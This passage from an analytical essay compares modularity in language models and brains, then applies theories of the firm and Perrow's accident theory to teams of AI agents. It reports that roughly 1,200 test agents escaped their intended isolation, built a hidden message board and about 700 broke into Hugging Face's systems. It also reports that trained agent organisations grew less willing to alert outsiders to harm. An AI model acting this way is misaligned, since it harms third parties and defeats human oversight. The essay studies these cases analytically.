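Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of the change. But ablating the top 5% of neurons for one task lowers performance on tasks in other domains by almost 17 points, so the separation is sharp only among the most important neurons. Someone trying to remove one ability from a model without harming the others would have to be careful about how many neurons to ablate.

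To check whether the test problems themselves might produce the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-2 handled most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a division between language and everything else. This result makes it unlikely that the problems alone produce four groups. It is weaker evidence that the groups emerge as a model gains the abilities, because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both problems in a pair, which may have left few neurons for the method to find.

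Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, but this explains at most part of the pattern. When the researchers grouped the tasks by the meaning of their text instead of by shared neurons, the best agreement with the four domains was 0.39, half the figure for neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they adjusted for similarity of meaning, although the effect was much weaker under the strictest of these adjustments than under the others.

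Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks on people in a scanner. The results show that the models group tasks much as neuroscientists would expect a brain to group them. Scanning people as they do the same 46 tasks would show whether brains group them that way.

### From six models to a general principle

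Han and colleagues infer that modularity may be "a general principle of how intelligent systems tend to be organized". They reason as biologists do about the wings of bats and birds, treating modularity as a feature that arose separately in brains and language models. They also use the models to show that saving energy isn't necessary for specialisation. A brain saves energy by keeping most of its neurons quiet during any given task, but the models specialise even though nothing in their training penalises active neurons.

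They propose interference as the cause instead. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentence, work out a character's motives and judge whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If the same neurons carried all this information, the signals could get mixed up. Learning also causes interference when new training damages an old skill. Separate neurons would reduce both kinds of interference.

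Interference could affect both brains and artificial networks, so it is the sort of link that the specimen argument lacked. Han and colleagues did not test this link, but researchers could do so by training similar networks on one domain, on several domains in turn and on several at once, then checking whether specialised groups appear only where the domains would otherwise interfere with each other.

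The inference also depends on brains and language models being independent cases, which is doubtful because language models learn from human text. The six models aren't independent of each other either, because all are transformers (the standard design for language models) trained to predict human text. A network that acquired the same abilities without human text and still developed the same four groups would be much stronger evidence.

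Han and colleagues did not measure how densely the groups are wired, so the principle, even if it holds, concerns functional modularity. Their results therefore don't conflict with simulations of evolution in which networks' wiring stayed non-modular when selection favoured accuracy alone.

### Evidence for weaker specialisation

The evidence from other studies is more mixed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks that concern the form of language, such as grammar, with tasks that concern its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. For each of ten tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform it, in five models. The parts for form and the parts for use overlapped little, as one would expect if models resembled brains. But the parts for different form tasks also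 overlapped little with each other, whereas the human brain has a single network for them.

Hanna and colleagues did find some separation when they tested whether the part of the network for one task could perform another. Parts performed other tasks in their own group better than tasks in other groups. The disagreement with Han and colleagues may therefore be partly about what counts as a lot of overlap. In Han and colleagues' results, the neurons for two language tasks overlap by 9.9% on average, about ten times as much as those for a language task and a reasoning task. A reader could call that a language module or object that two language tasks still use mostly different neurons.

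In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) reached a more negative conclusion about three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They removed parts of each model's architecture to see which parts mattered for different sets of test questions, and linked the questions to skills such as memory, language and social understanding. They then grouped the skills that depended on similar parts. The groups did not match the categories that psychologists use, however much of the model the researchers removed. Groups of parts did have distinct mixtures of skills, so the models had some organisation, though it differed from the brain's.

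Bhandari and colleagues also tried to improve skills by training only the parts of a model associated with them, which should work well if skills are located in those parts. Training those parts changed the weights more than training the same number of random parts did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training the whole model worked best. They conclude that skills are less localised in these models than in the human brain, and compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as relying more on cooperation between regions. One sentence of their discussion calls skills in language models "more rigidly localized", but this contradicts their results.

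Both studies may be right about what they measured. Bhandari and colleagues examined components of the architecture, each containing many neurons. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains side by side in the same layers. A component that contains some neurons for grammar and others for arithmetic will look unspecialised as a whole. The studies also used different models, tasks and methods, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement comes from the size of the parts each examined.

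### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

A network can also have specialised parts when none of its neurons is specialised. Suppose one task depends on a quantity a, another depends on a quantity b, and two neurons have the activities

n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b

Each neuron carries information about both tasks, so switching off either neuron harms both tasks. But the sum of the two neurons' activities is 2a and their difference is 2b, so removing the sum while leaving the difference unchanged will disrupt the first task and spare the second. The two tasks therefore rely on different combinations of the same neurons.

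Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity on this basis. At the strictest level, the tasks use different neurons. At the next level, the tasks become separate after a rotation, which changes the axes used to measure the network's activity but preserves distances and angles. The two neurons above qualify as modular at this level because rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines one up with a and the other with b.

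The loosest level also allows stretching and slanting. If n₁ = 2a + b and n₂ = a + 2b, no rotation separates the tasks, because their directions are only about 37 degrees apart and a rotation cannot change that angle. Yet the two quantities are still recoverable:

a = (2n₁ − n₂)/3 and b = (2n₂ − n₁)/3

A transformation of this kind is an invertible linear map. Every network that meets a stricter definition also meets the looser ones, so loosening the definition can only change an answer from "no" to "yes".

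Saha and colleagues score a separation by removing the part of the activity assigned to each task and measuring the damage to both tasks. The score is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if that is negative. In one experiment, small recurrent networks reported either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Removing the part for motion lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8% and on colour from 87.2% to 83.6%. Removing the part for colour lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the score could hardly have exceeded 0.37. Separations based on single neurons or rotations scored close to zero.

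In their main recurrent-network experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks. One task required the network to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another required it to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers regard these two tasks as having no computation in common. They trained two versions of the network, each with a different activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its activity. One version used softplus, which keeps activity positive, and the other used tanh, which allows positive or negative activity.

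| Activation function | Score by neuron | Score after a rotation | Score after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers looked at individual units and concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure. They were right if modules are defined as sets of units, since a more thorough search for the best set raised the score only to 0.08. But the linear map separated the same two tasks fairly well. For softplus, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation. Since every rotation is a linear map, this shows that the search doesn't always find the best answer.

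Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in three language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They tested whether one part of a model's activity was better for finding sentences with the same grammatical structure and another for finding sentences with the same meaning. The score is 0 if both parts do equally well at a task and 1 if only the intended part succeeds. In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, both scores were 0 when the activity was divided by neuron. After a rotation, the scores were 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning. After a linear map, they were 0.95 and 0.79.

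This evidence is weaker than the recurrent-network result because the researchers didn't remove either part to see what the language model could still do. Removal matters because a network can store information in a place it hardly uses, as their own motion and colour experiment showed. Single directions in the network's activity predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, yet removing those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

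### Whether the looser definition can fail

Calling a network modular at the loosest level would tell us nothing about the network if the definition allowed every possible transformation of its activity. A transformation could then separate any two tasks by computing both answers itself and putting them in different places. Saha and colleagues allow only linear maps and limit how unevenly a map can stretch the activity, though some of their maps still stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

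They report several cases in which the definition does return "not modular":

- Two tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, never scored above 0.052 in either version of the network.
- Random maps with the same amount of stretching as the successful ones scored about 0.001 on motion and colour.
- Maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01 on the same tasks.
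- A family of image-recognition networks called ResNets showed little separation between the content of a picture and its artistic style, although most other designs did.

So a network can fail to meet the definition, and the ResNet results show that the definition can distinguish between networks given the same job. But in the recurrent networks, the result of the linear test depended on the choice of tasks. Both versions of the network separated unrelated tasks, and neither separated related ones. For tasks like these, we may learn more from the loosest definition about which tasks have something in common than about how a particular network is built.

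It also offers less to someone who wants to inspect a network part by part. Saha and colleagues had to choose two functions and collect examples that distinguish them before they could look for a map. An inspector who suspects a model has an unwanted ability could try the same approach, but it wouldn't provide a list of parts to check for abilities nobody has thought of.

The level of description matters for brains too. Saha and colleagues cite brain-scan studies that found no reliable separation between grammar and word meaning in the language network, even at the scans' finest resolution. Such scans could miss a separation that exists only in combinations of neurons. A claim that brains are modular and artificial networks are not, or that both are, therefore needs to specify the level at which each was tested.

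### A resemblance in how information is shared

Other research concerns a feature that connects the brain's specialised parts. According to global workspace theory, most brain processes run separately and without awareness, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many processes can read from. A person can then talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

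They started with information that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. For each layer they calculated

J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

Here h is the model's activity at that layer, h_final is its activity at the last layer, and E is an average over a thousand texts and over the current and later positions in each. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final. The researchers used J to find, for each word, the direction in which shifting the activity would generally make the model more likely to produce that word. They call the patterns made up of a few of these directions the J-space.

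Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe an experiment in which the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it was reading a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model then said that the passage was in French and that the country's currency before the euro was the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the main contents of the J-space likewise harmed complex reasoning but left fluent writing largely intact.

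The J-space was also small, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer. It held about 25 words at a time, which seemed to amount to roughly six distinct ideas. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. They regard the finding as a landmark, but list important differences between transformers and brains. Activity in a brain can circulate and sustain itself, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each word. It is also unclear whether ideas enter the J-space as abruptly as they enter human awareness.

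Another difference is that workspace theory predicts special neurons with long fibres that reach across the brain, whereas the J-space has no neurons of its own. It consists of directions in the activity of ordinary neurons that also carry other information. Dehaene and Naccache think the physical constraints of brains probably favoured dedicated cells. So the model may do something similar to what a brain does without being built the same way, and a search for specialised neurons would miss the J-space.

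Gurnee and colleagues selected the J-space only for its connection to words and then found that it had other features of a workspace, which makes it less likely that they defined it to fit the theory. There are still reasons for caution. Anthropic was studying its own model. The company's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment and that their theory had inspired much of the work. The model had also learned from text in which people describe their thoughts.

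The finding supports only part of the comparison with the brain. In the theory, the workspace links specialised processors that otherwise work in isolation, but Gurnee and colleagues see no obviously separate input processors in the model. A workspace also doesn't involve nesting or command.

### Larger and differently built models

The six models in Han's study range from 24 to 123 billion parameters, which allows a rough check on whether specialisation changes with size. Each ratio in the table is the figure within domains divided by the figure across domains, so a higher ratio means sharper specialisation.

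| Model | Parameters | Overlap ratio | Ablation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Specialisation shows no clear trend with model size. The larger Mistral model is more specialised than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model is slightly less specialised than the smaller one. Size seems to matter less than differences between developers, though six models are too few to be sure. These results make it reasonable to expect that a somewhat larger transformer, trained in a similar way on similar text, will also have groups of neurons that matter mainly for language or for formal reasoning. They give no reason to expect those groups to become more distinct, and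 the evidence for a separate group for social reasoning is already weak.

The forecast is less secure for models that differ from those Han and colleagues tested. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, in which developers divide part of the network into "experts" in advance. They cite research in which developers deliberately gave the experts brain-like specialities, and the resulting models reasoned as well as before and were easier to interpret. Because developers chose those specialities, this research does not show that ordinary training will produce them. Han and colleagues also measured neurons only at the point just before a short answer. A model that works through a hard problem in thousands of words might spread its reasoning over many steps, and their method would measure only the last one.

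Models that learn without human text would be the most informative, because they could show whether the likeness to brains comes from the text. Saha's recurrent networks are a small example, since they learned simple tasks without any text. Networks with softplus and tanh activation functions both separated unrelated tasks, which suggests that some separation doesn't depend on human writing. But only the softplus networks developed specialised neurons, even though both kinds learned all 11 tasks with more than 95% accuracy. A future model could therefore match today's models in ability and still lack specialised neurons because its developers chose a different activation function.

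## Whether structure predicts behaviour: firms and teams of AI agents

Even if advanced AI has the same structure as a brain or a firm, it may not behave like one. Firms are a good test of this because economists have explained in detail why companies have layers of managers, and developers now build teams of AI agents that look like small companies. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying how firms grow in order to understand how such teams will perform as they get larger. That advice is sound only if the reasons for a firm's structure also apply to agents.

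### Why firms have managers

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged each way of organising a firm's managers by how many managers it needs and how long the firm takes to turn incoming information into a decision. *Efficient Parallel Addition* answers two questions he left open. It uses the simplest task of this kind, adding up numbers, as a firm does when it totals its branches' sales.

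One person who adds up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 steps. If 512 people each add one pair at the same time, 512 subtotals remain after one round, 256 after two, and a single total after ten, because

log₂ 1,024 = 10

This tree of adders saves time, though it still takes 1,023 additions and each extra person saves less. Thirty-two people can each add 32 numbers in 31 steps, then combine their subtotals in five more, for a total of 36. Going from one person to 32 saves 987 steps, while going from 32 to 512 saves only another 26.

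The tree works because addition is associative, meaning the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect the total. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* explains that Radner studied associative tasks, where extra administrators let an organisation finish sooner or handle a faster flow of work. Many tasks can't be divided this way. For example, one cook can't ice a cake while another is still baking it.

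In 2000, Luis Garicano proposed a different reason for layers: workers solve common problems themselves and pass hard ones up to someone who knows more. Suppose 20 workers each meet ten problems a day, one of which is hard. The firm could train all 20 workers to solve the hard problems, or just one specialist. If she needs 20 minutes for each hard problem, she can solve the day's 20 in under seven hours, and the firm pays for the training once instead of 20 times.

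Neither theory fully explains why managers give orders. Radner's adders pass subtotals up, and Garicano's workers pass questions up and get answers back. Giving orders makes more sense if people's interests conflict, for example because employees would rather do less work. In *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) point out that delegation saves the person at the top from communicating with everyone but creates new incentive problems. They found that a firm can solve these problems completely if it monitors each person's contribution well enough and makes its contracts in the right order.

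Some of these limits may not apply to AI agents. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) points out that copies of one model have the same weights, can hand over all their work in progress instead of a summary, and can pursue a common objective. The table shows which premises still hold.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Does it hold for copied AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is limited | Radner, Garicano | Partly. An agent can read only so much at once, but its owner can run more copies |
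| Communication is costly | Garicano, Mookherjee and Reichelstein | Partly. Agents can share complete records, but reading them takes time and computing power |
| Expertise is scarce | Garicano | Mostly not between copies, though a cheap model might still pass hard problems to an expensive one |
| Interests conflict | Mookherjee and Reichelstein | Less so between copies with a common objective, but that objective may not be what their owner wants |
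| The work can be divided | Radner | This depends on the task, not on who does it |

If the theories apply wherever their premises hold, teams of agents should finish work sooner when it can be divided, but gain little when it has to be done in order. Copies of an agent should also need experts, and managers who write summaries, less than people do.

### Teams designed by engineers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and checked the results, so they come closest to a command hierarchy. Members of decentralised teams debated as equals. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also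 let members talk to each other. Every team had the same tools and was allowed the same total computation as the single agent, so each member of a larger team could use less.

The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
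| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The average change across all tasks and all four kinds of team was −0.3%. An orchestrator gave no general advantage. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web research, office tasks and Minecraft. Their overall success rate was 47.7%, compared with 46.3% for centralised teams and 46.6% for single agents.

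The contrast between finance and Minecraft fits Radner's premise about divisible work. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at a company's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team used up its budget on messages about the same job. It had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although a lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

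Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Garicano's theory implies something similar, because workers who can solve most problems themselves have less use for a manager. The rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two sets of software and command-line tasks. But decentralised teams did 5.6% better than single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

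The researchers estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are weaker support for having a supervisor than they seem, because they measure extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from records of what the agents wrote. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Once the researchers controlled for other differences between teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. Imas and colleagues repeat the figure of 17.2 without these qualifications.

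Orchestrators did catch some mistakes. Single agents left out relevant information they had already established. This happened in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had the most channels of communication, had the most trouble coordinating. Their agents misread messages or got in each other's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

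Larger teams also need more communication, which limits them as it limits firms. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and one of Google's smaller models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the tokens spent on coordinating outweighed the savings. The two team sizes may be close by coincidence, since the first study measured success and the second measured token use. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) tested teams of up to 256 agents. Teams whose members took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles beat centrally coordinated ones by 14%, though weaker models did better with a rigid structure. A language model scored the quality of the work.

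These studies compare whole designs, so it is hard to tell which feature made the difference. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) varied only one feature. Teams made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order up to two revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The same models filled the same roles in both teams.

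A theory of human organisations predicted that authority would make the reports clearer, because a decisive leader stops a group from settling on vague compromises. But reports from the teams without authority scored higher for clarity and usefulness, and the teams with authority used 51.5% more tokens. The first drafts were equally good, so the damage came from revision. Reports written under authority contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and each revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity on a 1-to-5 scale.

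The theory assumed that people who follow a leader come to share the leader's beliefs. Language models may instead comply by making their text more cautious. The two kinds of team differed by only about a tenth of a point, and the same five models that wrote the reports also judged them. Agachan and colleagues also conclude that authority helps when a manager can check the work, but their experiment doesn't show this. The product specifications were the part a script could check, and both kinds of team got nearly all of them right.

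The shape of a command hierarchy matters too. In experiments with teams of robots or other embodied agents, *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) found that hierarchies designed by people performed best and were the most compact and balanced. Those that a language model designed by itself were deeper and more lopsided, and performed worst. This fits Radner's concern with delay, since each extra layer takes time. But the human designers may also have assigned tasks better, which would improve results whatever the shape.

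### Teams that learn to organise themselves

In all these experiments, people either designed the structure themselves or asked a model to design it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to run whole organisations and watched what structure developed. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. They share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have done. Training rewards every agent equally for the organisation's overall result and sets a time limit, which gives them a reason to work in parallel.

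Radner's main prediction holds up well here. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, a single agent scored 23.8% and an organisation with up to eight specialists scored 39.0%. But a single agent that had to write as much text as the whole organisation scored 38.8%. The organisation's advantage was speed. It took an estimated 48 minutes per problem, while the long-working single agent took 132. Across 12 sets of tasks, the organisation matched that agent's scores in about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues could not have found this, because they compared success rates at a fixed budget and did not compare times.

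A middle layer of management also appeared during training. Early on, almost every specialist in the software projects reported to the chief executive, and only about 1% of hires were lead engineers, but by the end 11% were. In 1994 Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont had predicted that efficient firms would pass information through a hub when the information takes a lot of work to process, and the lead engineers became such hubs. The other specialists read a lead's work 15 times as often as a colleague's. In teams with a lead, the chief executive looked at the other specialists' work 89% less than in teams without one.

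Radner's theory predicts that a lead will summarise the work of those below for those above, but the leads in these organisations mostly built things. They took twice as many actions that directly produced something as other specialists did, and spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The most likely explanation is that a summary saves a human manager from reading everything, while these agents could simply open the lead's full record. If so, the prediction failed where one of its premises, that communication takes time and effort, was weakest.

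This is some of the best evidence that pressures on firms also act on AI, but there are reasons to discount it. General Reasoning, which trained the model, also ran the study. Its engineers created the post of chief executive, so training added only the middle layer. The model had also learned from text about human companies, including that software teams have lead engineers, so it is doubtful that this case is independent of human firms. The extra layer did not clearly improve results either. Leads became common in software, but organisations of eight agents did worse than a single agent on two of the three software benchmarks.

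### Accidents in complex systems

Theories of the firm mostly explain how well an organisation performs when its parts work as intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow asked how organisations fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene.

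Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water when it had too little, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was minor, but together they melted part of the reactor core. In his view, a university is also complex, but its parts are loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts another.

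Perrow thought that no structure could remove the danger in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. People on the spot need freedom to respond to the surprises that complexity brings, but tight coupling also requires them to obey central orders quickly and as rehearsed. Extra safety devices can make things worse because they add parts that can interact.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations combine the two forms of control that Perrow thought incompatible. A carrier has strict ranks, but when flying gets busy, whoever knows most makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, and officers encourage them to report their own mistakes.

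Each side reasonably criticises the other's evidence. Major accidents are so rare that a few safe decades prove little, and in 1993 Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons and found many alarming near misses. But Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling in advance. If people judge them only after an accident, almost any accident will seem to confirm the theory.

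An incident in July 2026 looks like the kind of accident Perrow described. Imas and colleagues report that about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test of their hacking skills, but found that they shared a store of software packages. They used it to build a message board, exchanged some 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would score them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

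The agents interacted through a link that the test's designers had not intended, which fits Perrow's idea of complexity. The evidence for tight coupling is weaker, because this account doesn't show that people had no time to intervene. It also doesn't show that the accident was unavoidable, since closing off the shared store would have removed that channel. The high rate of coordination failures in hybrid teams also fits the claim that more channels bring more trouble, but those failures were ordinary mistakes in small tests. To test Perrow's theory on AI, researchers would have to rate many systems for complexity and coupling before counting their accidents.

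The Berkeley researchers' reply is no easier to apply to AI, because the organisations they describe depend on things that teams of agents may lack. One is independent checking. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and err independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, and then the second adds nothing. Another is willingness to report problems. During training, Zarov and colleagues' agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to tell people outside the organisation what was happening. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they haven't tested that explanation.

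### From modules to inspection and gradual progress

Step 4 of the specimen argument was that modular AI will improve gradually and that people will be able to inspect it part by part. Zarov and colleagues' organisations are a counterexample to the claim about inspection. They divide into agents with separate jobs, such as building, testing and reviewing, and a person can read what each one writes. But the agents are up to nine copies of one network with 120 billion parameters, and they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. An inspector may learn which agent made a bad decision without learning what in the network led to it.

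Inspection can also fail because of the links between parts. In the July incident, the agents were supposed to be isolated, which would have been a good reason to check them one at a time. An inspector who did so would have missed the message board unless she noticed an agent using it. Simon's near-decomposable systems are easier to study because the links between their groups are weak, but an inspector has to establish that the links are weak before relying on this.

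Dividing a system into agents can still help, because messages between agents are easier to read than activity inside a neural network, and an orchestrator or a person can check them for errors. This supports the weaker claim that modularity can make some faults easier to find.

For the claim about gradual progress, Imas and colleagues' model of firms provides a counterexample. Suppose a product needs both coding and writing, and its quality depends on both skills:

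L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

An AI system with one module for each skill, rated 9 for coding and 1 for writing, has a quality of 1.8. Doubling the coding skill to 18 raises quality only to about 1.9, because the writing is still poor. Replacing the writing module instead with one rated 9 raises quality from 1.8 to 9. Both upgrades improve one part and leave the system modular, but the first barely changes its quality while the second increases it fivefold.

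If quality were instead the sum of the two skills, the same upgrades would raise it from 10 to 19 and from 10 to 18. Whether progress is smooth therefore depends on how the parts combine, and we can't learn that from a list of the parts.

Steady improvement in how well agents work together can also have sudden effects. In the same model, the most productive size for a firm is

size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

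where c measures how well its members coordinate. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75, about 17 when c is 0.9 and 174 when c is 0.99. At 1 there is no limit, and a firm gains from every agent it adds. In one version, with twelve human specialists at work, the researchers raise the coordination of AI smoothly from 0.80 to 1.04. When it reaches about 0.85, firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed by people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. As a counterexample, the model needs only to be possible, but it can't tell anyone how likely such a jump is.

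## How forecasts made by analogy have turned out

People can also judge analogies by comparing the predictions based on them with what happened. The best evidence of this kind comes from a study of strikes, takeovers and border disputes. For AI there are only scattered forecasts, and few of them have fully resolved.

### A controlled test

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004; journal version 2007), Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies help experts predict how conflicts end. They described eight real conflicts and disguised those that had already ended. In one, nurses threatened more strikes, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. For each conflict, experts chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes.

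Some experts relied on unaided judgement. Others listed similar cases, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and chose from a list of possible outcomes the one closest to how each case had ended. Green and Armstrong then followed a fixed rule, taking the outcome chosen for the most similar case as the forecast. One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telephone company, listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the outcome chosen for the bank takeover became the forecast.

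| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports pay dispute | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Factory investment | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Water dispute | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
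| **Average correct** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

Unaided experts barely beat chance when forecasting conflicts. Undergraduates did almost as well, with 29% of their forecasts correct, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007). Forecasts made with structured analogies were more accurate, but most of the gain came from the sports and water disputes. Across the other six conflicts, the average gain was under five percentage points.

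Knowing relevant cases helped experts more than years of experience did. Their forecasts were right 38% of the time when they could think of only one similar case, and 56% when they could think of at least two. Accuracy rose to 60% when they also knew the closest case at first hand, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

Green and Armstrong also tried pooling the cases, as pluralists recommend. When they chose the outcome that most of the analogies pointed to, instead of that of the closest analogy, accuracy fell from 46% to 40%. Three other ways of pooling did no better. Perhaps experts who knew several cases did well mainly because they were more likely to know a good one.

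The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted experts who had tried and failed to think of a similar case as users of unaided judgement. Everyone in the analogies group therefore knew of a similar case, and they may have been better informed to begin with. This is less of a worry because the experts who could think of nothing scored 34%, slightly better than the rest of the unaided group.

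The study is a weak guide to forecasts about advanced AI. Someone predicting the end of a nurses' strike can look at many earlier strikes, but nobody has watched other societies build advanced AI. A neuroscientist may know brains very well but has never seen one evolve. The researchers could also list the possible outcomes of a strike in advance, which is much harder for a new technology.

The method suits narrower questions about AI, such as how long a data centre will take to build. Green and Armstrong retell the story of a small team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was designing a school course. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After they had made their guesses, Kahneman asked one member, an experienced course designer, to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of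 the others had finished in under seven years, which he had known when he made his own guess.

### Many modest tools

The economist Robin Hanson has long predicted that AI will advance through many modest tools instead of one great discovery. Economies grow mostly through many small innovations, and he thinks brains may be general for a similar reason. On this view, people can do so many things because evolution gave them a very large set of mental modules that they can connect in many ways.

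He compares this toolbox to the chemistry of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need at any one time. The surplus uses up resources, but it makes useful new combinations easier to evolve. He cites a toy problem in which four logic gates are enough to produce every required result, but random changes easily lead to improvements only when there are sixteen. He reasons that if nobody discovers a grand theory of intelligence, developers will also have to collect tools, and AI will improve fairly continuously. He allows for exceptions, such as an unusually powerful tool or a job that AI can do only once it has enough tools.

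Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), based on how people develop technology. He expected AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, including some that would help develop new services. Together they could do what people imagine a single superintelligent agent doing, so nobody would need to build the agent.

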